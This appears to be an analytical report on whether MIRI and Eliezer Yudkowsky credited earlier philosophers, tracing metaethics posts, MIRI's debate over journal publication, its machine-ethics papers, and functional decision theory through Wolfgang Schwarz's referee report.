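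Yudkowsky thought Muehlhauser was badly wrong about the philosophical posts. Philosophers have defended so many positions that a patient reader can find one that resembles almost any conclusion, much as Leibniz's theory of monads resembles timeless quantum mechanics, though only slightly. Yudkowsky thought most of the substance of a piece of philosophy lies in its motives, its arguments, the exact form of its conclusion and what the author goes on to do with it, so someone who shares only the rough conclusion has not done the same work. Saying that philosophical puzzles arise in the brain, for example, is different from showing which mental process produces a particular puzzle. Besides himself, he named only Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, as someone who had really shown this.

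Yudkowsky also objected that some works on the list came out after the posts they supposedly anticipated. He thought it a grave sin to make his views sound like a standard academic position when they are not one. He expected the list to persuade people that they had already covered the academic literature by reading LessWrong, so they would not go and read it. He would have preferred to tell them about books written in the same spirit with different content. He noted that a longtime reader had already tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original.

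Muehlhauser answered that he had written only that the posts on evolution "mostly" cover textbook material and that the metaethics "shares much in common" with other theories, not that the arguments were the same. Yudkowsky replied that readers automatically ignore such qualifiers. Muehlhauser also reported a different experience of readers, saying that most of those he met overestimated how original the Sequences were, and that hardly any knew the counterparts in Railton and Jackson unless they had studied metaethics. He noted that many of Yudkowsky's posts cite related work but most do not, which is normal for blogs. He said he had chosen recent books because they summarise older research, and that only one item on his list consisted almost entirely of later work.

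He nevertheless edited the post to say that most of the content of the Sequences is probably original. He agreed that he could have spent a paragraph on this, and said that in future he would show Yudkowsky any post that Yudkowsky was likely to dispute. One commenter explained that the matter was sensitive because donors could treat the Sequences as evidence of Yudkowsky's talent when deciding whether to fund MIRI, so a post that made him look less original could cost the institute money. This gave both men a reason to care about Yudkowsky's reputation for originality, but it does not show that Yudkowsky left out a reference to protect it.

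### Credit and objections

Yudkowsky was largely right about the science. Muehlhauser himself had described its academic background as obvious, and a writer who makes clear that he is presenting textbook biology is not neglecting anyone's work.

His complaint about dates is also fair for *Thou Art Godshatter*. Muehlhauser listed books on neuroscience and on how the brain handles choices from 2009, 2010 and 2011, and Yudkowsky could not have cited any of them in 2007. Recent surveys suit a reader who wants to learn more, but showing that a writer neglected earlier work requires citing the older papers behind those surveys. The metaethical examples don't have this problem, since Sobel's paper dates from 1994 and Jackson's book, *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, from 1998. Jackson's book was also well known. The philosopher Stephen Yablo began his review, *Red, Bitter, Best*, by saying that every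 analytic philosopher should buy it, except that most of them probably had it already.

Jackson held that moral words refer to properties that one could in principle describe without moral language. He thought that which properties these are depends on the moral outlook people would reach by refining their present one through argument. Yudkowsky makes a very similar claim about what moral words mean when he describes a fixed computation with a built-in list of persuasive arguments, so Jackson's view counts as a precedent for that claim. Muehlhauser named no precedent for the AI that rewrites its programmer or for the two calculators, and much of the argument in *Morality as Fixed Computation* depends on these examples. Yudkowsky therefore had a reasonable case that he was not repeating Jackson, but a weaker case for not mentioning him.

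It is harder to tell whether Sobel's criticism applies. Sobel criticised ideal advisor theories, and Yudkowsky had explicitly refused to define "should" by what a fully informed person would do. But his computation includes the arguments that would sway people if they heard them, so it still seems to depend on an idealised listener, a point Ord had pressed in August 2008. That dependence could expose it to the same criticism.

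Yudkowsky also weakened his defence by conceding that the metaethics posts had basically failed as exposition. He doubted that Muehlhauser understood them and knew of no equivalent in academic language. Ord, whom Yudkowsky had called "a pro", had misread the theory too. If a professional philosopher and MIRI's own director could not tell what the theory was, other readers could hardly judge for themselves that it differed from Jackson's. A page explaining how the two theories differ would have helped them more than a citation.

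The dispute was mostly about credit, but several readers were more concerned that the posts treated contested questions as settled. One of them, Thrasymachus, criticised the Sequences' defence of compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if physical causes determine everything they do. Only a small majority of the relevant philosophers were compatibilists, yet LessWrong treated the question as closed. Thrasymachus found nothing in the posts beyond undergraduate level, no discussion of the common objections and no reply to anyone who argues the other side. *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* quotes a similar complaint from Ord about ethics. Many LessWrong posts treated moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, as almost certainly false, although 56.3 per cent of philosophers in a large survey accepted it or leaned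 towards it. Ord called this a clear case of overconfidence by non-experts.

A writer who owes nothing to earlier philosophers still has to deal with their objections, especially when the argument is new. Another commenter made the practical point that critics of Yudkowsky's positions should not have to reinvent the philosophy in order to reply. Yudkowsky did neglect earlier philosophy in this sense in his posts on value and morality, even if one accepts everything he said about how his work differed from other people's.

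His reasons had more to do with philosophy than with blogging. In an earlier argument with Muehlhauser, he had compared rejecting libertarian free will, which requires choices that prior causes do not determine, to grade school arithmetic, and he faulted philosophers for still debating such things. He wanted them to explain how the brain produces the puzzle of free will. He had heard that Daniel Dennett might have done so, in books he had not read. He also saw no need for allies in academic philosophy, since MIRI was not trying to reform it.

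Yudkowsky wrote *An Alien God* and *Thou Art Godshatter* for the same blog within two weeks of each other, and nobody checked either. *An Alien God* names Monod and Paley, while *Thou Art Godshatter* names no philosopher. The format cannot explain this difference, but his low opinion of philosophy does. The blog let him act on that opinion, because Ord could ask where the fixed question came from but could not delay publication until Yudkowsky answered.

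## MIRI's 2011 debate about journals, and the papers it wrote

Muehlhauser began urging MIRI to write for academics in March 2011, eighteen months before he listed the academic counterparts of the Sequences. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, the post in which he imagined rewriting the CEV essay, he also claimed that almost every other research institute that had existed for ten years had publications in established peer-reviewed journals, while MIRI had none. The papers that he and others at MIRI wrote for academics in this period cite far more philosophy than Yudkowsky's posts do. But Yudkowsky did not write those papers, so the difference could just as easily be due to the authors as to the format.

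### No papers in journals

Muehlhauser thought that staying out of journals let MIRI's researchers work faster, because they didn't have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers and then write in the style academics expected. But he also thought it had kept academics from learning of MIRI's advances, because nobody had explained them in academic language or in the journals academics read. By then he had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, and he thought the field had not yet got as far as Yudkowsky had in about 2001.

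The claim about journals appears to be accurate. By March 2011 people at MIRI had published chapters in academic books, including Yudkowsky's two in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They also had papers in the proceedings of at least two conferences on computing and philosophy, in Tokyo in 2009 and in Europe in 2010. None of these was a journal article. But Muehlhauser exaggerated when he wrote that MIRI had not shared its work with academics in their own language, because the Tokyo papers did.

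He gave five reasons for publishing in journals. Many donors knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would think MIRI more credible if it had journal articles. Its views would look less cultish. Staff could answer questions such as "Why not just program the AI to maximize human happiness?" with a short, well-referenced paper instead of dozens of interlinked posts. Able people in machine ethics who might never have heard of Yudkowsky, such as Gert-Jan Lokhorst, might start working on MIRI's problems. Finally, critics would find mistakes.

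Crediting earlier writers was not among the reasons. Muehlhauser treated citation mainly as something journals required, but he also told authors to send a late draft to the philosophers whose work they discussed most. He thought philosophers get so little attention that they would probably read it and suggest other papers. Their comments could improve an argument more than an ordinary referee's report, because philosophers are well placed to notice when someone has misread them.

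Citation also took a lot of work. In the comments, Muehlhauser said that for his own paper on AI he had downloaded every paper he could find under about ten search terms, skimmed them all and read the important ones closely. MIRI seemed to have nobody trained mainly in philosophy, and many papers were behind paywalls, though Muehlhauser suggested that volunteers with university accounts could fetch them. An author without training or library access may miss a precedent in any format, but nobody expects a blogger to spend weeks looking for one.

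### The case against journals

In April 2011 Muehlhauser posted four arguments for the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that Yudkowsky's web documents and Bostrom's online preprints seemed to have received more attention and had more influence than journal articles. Journal articles also took a lot of time, money and expertise. Reviewers were biased, and journals disfavored novelty. Finally, it was easier to influence academics who already had a reputation, as MIRI's Carl Shulman was doing.

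Readers objected to two of these. One pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, so their success online was no argument against journals. Another thought that Shulman had been a co-author, which would mean MIRI was already publishing in journals. The reply was that he was usually just thanked in the papers. Under that arrangement, the established academic decides which earlier work to cite.

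One commenter had just read a dissertation by a philosophy student at Rutgers, whose department ranked second in the world. The dissertation was about how to act when unsure what is right, including strategies that would help people reach whatever goals they might have under various idealizations. Its introduction named three inspirations: Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which MIRI had published on its website in 2001. The student discussed Yudkowsky at greater length than Mill or Rawls. So at least one trained philosopher had found a self-published document and given it full credit. Yudkowsky did not give any moral philosopher full credit in his 2004 essay.

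The dissertation is a single case, and the commenter who described it still favoured publishing in mainstream venues. Someone else checked Google Scholar and found that academics had cited each of Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* more often than his much older online introduction to Bayesian reasoning. Academics could find MIRI's web documents, but they seem to have cited the book more readily.

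Another commenter came close to stating the causal hypothesis, writing that peer review "keeps the author honest" because reviewers can stop an author from making unreasonable claims or describing earlier work in a "grossly selective way". People in the thread also argued about Grigori Perelman, who had posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv instead of sending it to a journal. His case shows that work can be correct without a journal's approval, but it has little bearing on citation. Mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, whereas a reader has to know the earlier literature to notice a missing reference.

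One reader proposed leaving journal publication to FHI. This would have suited both institutes, but FHI's researchers could have credited earlier work only on the ideas they chose to write about. Newcomers would have kept reading MIRI's own documents, which would not have changed.

A reader asked Muehlhauser whether he would argue the case against journals as fully as he had argued the case for them. He said he probably wouldn't take the time. He continued to write for academic publication.

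### What papers were for

After Muehlhauser became executive director, a LessWrong user told him, in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, that essentially no academics believed MIRI was doing high-quality research. Many people on LessWrong still doubted that papers were worth the effort. In a June 2012 post, Alyssa Vance argued that academic papers are a terrible place for discussion because they take months or years to appear, hardly anyone reads them, and people outside universities often can't get them. Vance also argued that academia selects for conformity, and that MIRI's ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists.

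Muehlhauser agreed about the conversations. In his reply, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI* (2012), he reported that a three-hour conversation he had just had with Yudkowsky and two others had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could. But MIRI wrote papers less to make discoveries than to reach busy people who ignored anything without peer review, and to avoid explaining everything in person. Papers had already brought in some important people. Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny had come to the subject through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste".

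He also said that papers made him a more careful writer, because they more or less forced him to organise his argument and connect it to existing research more thoroughly than he might have otherwise. He contrasted this with the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, in which he thought every other paragraph had five possible meanings and there were no references to check. This is good evidence that format matters, because he already believed in citing sources. But Muehlhauser was describing the conventions of papers in general. An author who follows them in a self-published report has the same reason to look for references, even though no referee will ask for them.

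Vance replied that MIRI could get the same benefit with fairly little effort by writing well-organised blog posts with citations. Muehlhauser thought this underestimated the work. He said Yudkowsky, for example, found this kind of writing very difficult, so his papers still read like long blog posts and had very few citations. If so, moving from posts to papers had not changed Yudkowsky's habits much, which counts against the causal hypothesis. Muehlhauser had worked closely with Yudkowsky, but he gave his impression without counting citations, and the only paper he named was the self-published essay on CEV.

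The exchange also shows how little power a referee had over MIRI. Vance knew of a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to publish one paper. Muehlhauser explained that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals or on satisfying their advisors. MIRI's researchers did not have that worry, so if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that they did not think improved the paper, they would send it elsewhere. When reviewers commented on his two chapters for a Springer volume, Muehlhauser used the comments he found helpful and ignored the rest, and he thought the chapters were much better as a result. He wanted to know what he had missed, but a referee had little influence over someone at MIRI who thought the philosophy irrelevant.

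### Two short papers for Tokyo

The 2009 Tokyo papers show what MIRI's researchers cited when they wrote for machine ethicists under light refereeing. The conference had a session on the ethics of robots, and the blog of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two leading machine ethicists, carried the call for papers, *CFP* (2009). Authors had to submit an abstract by 15 July, heard a month later whether the organisers had accepted it, and had to send the finished paper by 15 September. Abstracts could be up to 1,000 words, according to Mogi (2009), who chaired another session. The organisers therefore accepted papers before the final versions were due, and had little opportunity to make authors add a missing reference.

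In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) nevertheless addressed machine ethicists directly. Some machine ethicists had proposed building machines on consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of an act make it right or wrong. Shulman and his co-authors replied that consequentialism is a large family of theories. These theories differ in what LessWrong's *Moral divergence* calls "free variables", the many points on which a consequentialist has to take a position. For example, one theory may judge outcomes by pleasure and another by the satisfaction of desires. The paper classifies the versions philosophers had proposed and compares a machine built to follow one of them with a human who professes the same principles. It concludes that machine ethics will need to draw on moral psychology.

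The abstract alone cites a paper by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit twice and one by the philosopher James Moor once. Wallach and his co-authors had already acknowledged the variety of consequentialist theories as a serious challenge, and Shulman and colleagues engaged with their work by setting out to develop that point. In a companion paper, *Machine ethics and superintelligence* (2009), they questioned one of the field's usual assumptions, that artificial agents will have limited abilities and will develop gradually within human society. They granted that this describes the near future well but argued that it need not hold for machines that match or surpass people.

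Each paper is only three pages long in the proceedings, so neither could discuss much philosophy. But they show that people at MIRI were citing machine ethicists well before Muehlhauser's campaign, probably without a referee asking them to.

### A chapter with 186 references

MIRI's work later reached journals too. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposed responses to AI risk, for example, was a MIRI technical report before it appeared in *Physica Scripta*. A book chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), allows a closer comparison with the blog. It argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* without naming a philosopher. Muehlhauser and Helm thank anonymous reviewers in their chapter, which appeared in the Springer volume.

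Muehlhauser and Helm ask readers to imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. The genie takes its instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience for ever. If told to minimise suffering, it will painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might find it easier to rewire people so that they only want to lie on the ground.

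Muehlhauser and Helm then apply the same test to machines. A very capable AI would find ways around any rule that kept it from its goals, and rules can also conflict. An AI that learned morality from examples might learn the wrong lesson. They repeat a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day.

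The second half of the chapter covers psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people don't know their own values well enough to write them down. They recommend extrapolating those values instead, and present CEV as one of a family of theories that philosophers had already developed.

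The chapter has 186 references. About 49 are to moral philosophy and about 24 to machine ethics, though a few works, such as Timothy Schroeder's book on desire, could be counted in either group. Three are self-citations, and eight are to work by other people at MIRI. A blogger's idea gained dozens of philosophical references on its way into a refereed book, which at first sight is what the causal hypothesis predicts.

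However, Muehlhauser and Helm cite most of those works without discussing them. Three passages contain 28 of the 49 references. Nine represent the main positions in metaethics, which they list before saying that they don't want to enter those debates. Twelve more represent a dozen moral theories, which they invite readers to test because they have no space to do so themselves. The last seven are works on "ideal preference" theories. One is Sobel's 1994 paper, but they don't mention that it attacks such theories.

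Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter does use some philosophers' arguments. Its point about painlessly killing everyone comes from a 1958 objection by R. N. Smart. A step in its case for extrapolation comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on desires about one's own desires. Someone may want cake but wish they didn't, so their present wants may not be what they would choose to want. The chapter also answers the machine ethicists by explaining why both rules and learning from examples would fail in a sufficiently powerful machine.

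The reviewers were probably not responsible for most of these references. Muehlhauser had already read widely in machine ethics by March 2011. The abstract that Muehlhauser and Helm (2011) released that November, under the chapter's earlier title *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, already promised arguments from moral philosophy. They also posted drafts on LessWrong, where readers acted as unofficial reviewers. In the comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, one complaint was that the chapter never explained its "Golem Genie", and another was that it hardly discussed solutions and "just ends". The published version explains what a golem is, citing a history of Jewish magic and a Terry Pratchett novel, and has a section on next steps. The reviewers may have asked for the same changes, but the forum readers, who had no power to refuse publication,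 could have prompted them.

### Reference lists on LessWrong

Muehlhauser also cited academic work on the blog, where writers could cite as fully as they liked. His LessWrong post *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* summarizes the philosopher's paper and ends with a formal list of nine references. Six are to philosophers' work on minds and machines, and none is a self-citation. He also posted part of a planned book on LessWrong. *BOOK DRAFT: 'Ethics and Superintelligence'* is written in the style of contemporary English-language philosophy and links to its bibliography.

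These posts are weaker evidence of how Muehlhauser usually blogged, because anyone summarising Chalmers would tend to cite the philosophers Chalmers discusses, and the draft was meant to become a book. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is a better comparison, because it shares a subject and an author with the refereed chapter. Muehlhauser and Williamson cited 12 works of relevant philosophy in that LessWrong post, about a quarter of the number in the chapter. But they answered Sobel's objections at length, while the chapter cites his 1994 paper only once, in a list.

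Lack of space may explain the difference. The chapter covers intelligence, moral theory, neuroscience and extrapolation, and Muehlhauser and Helm say more than once that they have no room for a topic. The post had a single subject and no length limit. Williamson's contribution may also have mattered. But if refereeing were the main reason that MIRI's writers engaged with philosophers, we would expect the chapter to deal with Sobel more fully than the post did.

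Within MIRI, then, citation depended more on the writer than on the format. Muehlhauser cited philosophers in posts, reports and refereed chapters, and he said that Yudkowsky cited few people even in papers. Muehlhauser did find that writing papers made him more thorough, but that was partly why he had chosen to write them.

MIRI responded to Yudkowsky's habits by having other people do the reading. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter argued that a literature review would keep Yudkowsky from repeating existing work, and another answered that Muehlhauser and his remote research assistants "have this angle covered". They could supply references for an idea once Yudkowsky had published it, but by then he had already worked it out without considering the philosophers' objections, as he had with CEV.

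## Decision theory: from blog posts to one rejected paper and one published paper

Yudkowsky did some of MIRI's academic writing himself. In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, he helped take one idea from forum posts in 2009 to a self-published report, a preprint and a submission to a philosophy journal. The journal's editors rejected the submission, and one of the referees later posted much of his report on his own blog. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy* published another paper on the same idea, by Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares and an academic decision theorist. Readers can rarely follow an idea through so many formats, and even more rarely know what a referee asked for.

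### Newcomb's problem

The idea grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right 99 per cent of the time in similar cases, has already put the million in box B if she expected the person to take it alone, or left it empty if she expected them to take both.

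People who take only box B find the million 99 times out of 100, so they average $990,000. People who take both usually get $1,000 and occasionally $1,001,000, averaging $11,000. But the predictor has gone by the time the person chooses. Taking both boxes then yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the person gains $1,000 either way.

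Philosophers built a general theory on each line of reasoning. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, so they should take one box. According to causal decision theory (CDT), they should choose the act that would cause the best outcome. A follower of CDT compares what each act would cause while holding everything else fixed, including the contents of box B. If she thinks box B is full with probability *p*, she expects *p* × $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 more from both, so she takes both whatever *p* is.

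EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because learning that she smokes would be bad news, although giving up does nothing for her health. A follower of CDT smokes because she enjoys it. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that nobody could consistently take one box and also smoke. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out to show that someone could consistently do both.

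### Choosing the output of a procedure

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor in Newcomb's problem models how the agent reasons, so the model and the agent compute roughly the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators that both display 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. When the agent imagines that her procedure's output is "one box", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. She expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not model her reasoning, so she treats her risk of cancer as fixed and smokes.

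The formal difference is in what the agent imagines changing. Let V be the value of the outcome, P her beliefs, G a graph of what depends on what, and x what she has observed. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable in the graph and updates only the variables that depend on it. A follower of CDT chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x)

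and a follower of FDT chooses the *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)).

She sets her physical act in CDT, and the output of the procedure that produces the act in FDT.

The second formula has a serious gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working out what would happen if a function's output were different. A function's output is a matter of logic, so if it is "one box", asking what would happen if it were "both boxes" is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. They called a closely related problem, how to work out which things depend on a function's output, perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

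They also applied FDT to cases in which people deal with one another, such as one in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect because neither can affect the other's choice, while twins who follow FDT both cooperate because they know that the same procedure is producing both choices. The philosopher David Lewis had shown in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form.

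Blackmail produces a stranger result. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000, but makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. A follower of CDT who receives the threat pays, while a follower of FDT still refuses, because people whose decision procedure leads them to refuse rarely receive such threats. With these amounts, refusing is better on average as long as the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment in less than 0.1 per cent of cases.

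### Three years without Spohn

Yudkowsky described an earlier version, timeless decision theory (TDT), on LessWrong in 2009, and MIRI published his fuller account as a report in 2010. Also in 2009, forum member Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which introduced what people now call updateless decision theory. In Dai's version, an agent chooses a whole policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and judges it by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything.

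In the 2010 report, one of Yudkowsky's arguments for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the smoking case involves a follower of CDT who is offered two binding commitments. The first would make her take only box B, and would take effect before the predictor makes a prediction. The second would make her give up smoking before any cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it makes the predictor likely to fill the box, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. The two cases must therefore differ in some way that matters to a rational agent, even though in both she cannot change the relevant fact by the time she acts.

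In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser reported that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already published much the same method, in 2003 and 2005. Spohn and Yudkowsky both described Newcomb's problem with Pearl's causal graphs and added a node for the agent's decision process, which Spohn called an intention node and Yudkowsky a logical node. In both versions, the agent intervenes on that node and chooses the value with the highest expected utility. Muehlhauser added that the two men had quite different motives and developed the method differently.

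People on the forum had discussed TDT for years, but nobody seems to have noticed Spohn's work until Muehlhauser and another member found it independently in the summer of 2012, according to Muehlhauser. Anyone on LessWrong, where many readers cared about this problem, could have pointed Spohn out in a comment. Open comments are evidently a poor substitute for a reader who knows the literature. Another commenter's remark suggests that TDT was not the only such case. A forum member had developed an approach to cooperation between AIs that was essentially the same as "program equilibrium", an academic idea about players who submit programs that can read one another's code.

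The main reply to Muehlhauser was that Spohn lacked an important part of the theory. A commenter agreed that the two theories looked very similar, but said that Spohn had tried in 2003 to justify cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and could not give a good argument. The commenter said that Spohn lacked the idea of a decision as an algorithm, and so could not explain how two runs of the same algorithm are logically correlated. Yudkowsky similarly thought that other people had not invented TDT, since they could not formalise why one should cooperate, though he acknowledged a debt to "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's informal case for cooperating with people who reason as you do.

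Yudkowsky also objected to Muehlhauser's statement that both theories cut the decision node off from its causes. He said that in TDT, knowing the algorithm but not its output makes those causes irrelevant, so there is no need to cut anything. Muehlhauser remembered Yudkowsky using the word "severing" to explain it, but he checked a recording of the conversation, found that he had misremembered, and corrected the post.

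Spohn therefore anticipated FDT's account of where the agent should intervene, but not its explanation of why a twin's choice should vary with one's own. Without that explanation, FDT would be only a way of drawing Newcomb's problem, so Yudkowsky had a good claim to have added something. But he had worked out where the agent should intervene without knowing that Spohn had already published the idea.

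### One sentence for the precedents

After 2012 MIRI's researchers did cite Spohn. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists him in its references, together with a 2010 paper by Christopher Meacham on agents who bind themselves in advance. It was a preprint, so no journal referee asked for the Spohn citation, which more likely came from Muehlhauser's post.

The May 2018 version of *Functional Decision Theory* lists 47 references. About 22 are works by philosophers on rational choice, another eight or so concern conditionals and impossible suppositions, and two are self-citations. It is much better referenced than Yudkowsky's CEV essay. Yudkowsky and Soares also use some of this philosophy. They borrow a theorem from James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, and they use a 1977 paper by Spohn to argue that a follower of EDT who starts out certain enough of what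 she will do can end up doing anything.

They give much less attention to the closest precedents. In one sentence, they name Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky, Dai, the AI researcher Gary Drescher and the philosopher David Gauthier as people who had explored similar ideas. They do not explain how any of these earlier theories differs from FDT, so this report classes their treatment of Spohn's theory as a mention.

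The dates in that sentence are also misleading. It cites Spohn's 2012 paper, which Muehlhauser had described as an update of Spohn's earlier work, instead of the 2003 and 2005 papers. A reader who sees Spohn (2012) next to Yudkowsky (2010) and Dai (2009) would naturally conclude that Spohn came last. In his 2012 argument with Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky had complained about citations to books published after his own posts, but here a late citation worked in his favour, probably by accident.

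### The referee's report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended allowing resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. He found their decision understandable. He wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this paper did only the first.

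One of Schwarz's six numbered complaints was about precedents. FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the proposal in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Both philosophers were responding to cases like blackmail and the twins. Schwarz wrote that the paper mentioned neither proposal, and he asked for an explanation of how FDT relates to them, so adding two citations would not have been enough.

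Gauthier held that a rational person would become disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition, and would then do so even when cheating would benefit them more. Fisher's theory belongs to the same family. *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz, 2022) describes the common idea as choosing an act because people who do well are disposed to choose it, and also puts FDT and Meacham's theory in this family. Spohn's argument for one-boxing is related. He thinks people should commit to it in advance even if they don't expect to ever meet the predictor.

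The charge of omission needs some qualification. The public preprint cites Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", though not his book. Schwarz may have meant only the book, or he may have refereed a version without the article. The preprint does not cite Fisher, but Fisher's paper may never have appeared in a journal, since Schwarz's 2022 reference to it has no date or publisher. If so, Schwarz was asking MIRI's researchers to credit an informally published manuscript that they could easily have missed.

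Even so, comparing FDT with these theories would have helped the argument. Schwarz wondered why the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might well be true. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this in the preprint, where they consider an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, a proposal they present as a variant of their own theory. They reply that the predictor is predicting the function she really has, so she would still have to imagine that function giving a different output. If they had known that philosophers held similar views, they could have tested this reply against theories already worked out in detail.

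The theories might recommend different choices in one of Schwarz's examples. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore advises him to have children. An agent who considered only the effects of his own disposition would not have this reason, because that disposition had no effect on his father. Yudkowsky and Soares could have used the comparison to explain why the output of a shared procedure matters more than one person's character, or to reconsider whether it does.

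### Citing the opposition without answering it

Schwarz also objected to how the paper treated CDT. Philosophers have worked out many detailed versions, and he said that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored almost all of them in favour of Pearl's, which he thought comparatively sketchy. The preprint does cite Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms, who each developed a version. Yudkowsky and Soares say they use Pearl's because it is among the easiest to formalise, and they acknowledge in a note that CDT can be formalised in other ways. Their choice would be reasonable if their criticisms applied equally to the other versions.

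According to Schwarz, "Functional Decision Theory" makes at least one claim about CDT that the works it cites don't support. It claims that followers of CDT also have to imagine something logically impossible, namely that their body does one thing while their decision function outputs another. If this were true, FDT's reliance on impossible suppositions would be much less embarrassing. Schwarz replied that someone who imagines taking one box normally imagines having decided to take it, and that nothing in the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce or Skyrms requires otherwise. All three are in the paper's bibliography. If Schwarz is right, a closer reading of them would have corrected the claim, but a referee who checked only the reference list would not have noticed the mistake.

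Schwarz said the main reason for the rejection was the paper's presentation, which was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", rather than either of these complaints. For example, the paper moved between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if "one box" were FDT's output. On the first reading, FDT would be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen, and not a rival to it. He also doubted that the paper could use Joyce's theorem, which assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under a supposition. An agent who supposes that a mathematical truth is false, while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, seems to break that condition. The public version also contains smaller slips, such as an average of $999,000 for taking one box where the correct figure is $990,000.

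Schwarz denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. He noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, and he thought the paper could probably have been accepted after a few more rounds of major revision. He also disagreed with FDT, but said he had not counted that against the paper, since he is rarely convinced by published papers.

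This is mixed evidence for the causal hypothesis. The omissions had survived both the move from a forum to a formal paper and a first round of refereeing and revision. But a specialist referee noticed them, whereas no one on LessWrong had publicly pointed out the omission of Spohn in three years. The referee could recommend against publication until the authors dealt with the omissions, but he could not make them finish doing so once the editors had rejected the paper. In 2022 he was still citing it as a preprint.

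A referee can miss precedents too. In March 2019 a reader of Schwarz's blog recommended a paper that John Leslie had published in 1991 in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. Leslie imagines someone who, by killing a bird with a stone, ensures that their perfect clone does the same, and he applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. His reasoning is very close to the reasoning about twins in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not cite Leslie's paper, and Schwarz does not mention it in the parts of his referee's report that he published, though he left out several of his smaller complaints.

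### What the forum knew

LessWrong readers discussed the report in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, where they mostly defended FDT's advice about blackmail. One complained that Yudkowsky's Arbital articles had already dealt with the objections. Another argued that a person who seems to be facing blackmail can't assume that the threat is real, because they may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. If that predicted person refuses, the real one never receives the threat. A third reader answered that the paper did not mention this argument, so nobody should blame academic philosophers for failing to grasp it.

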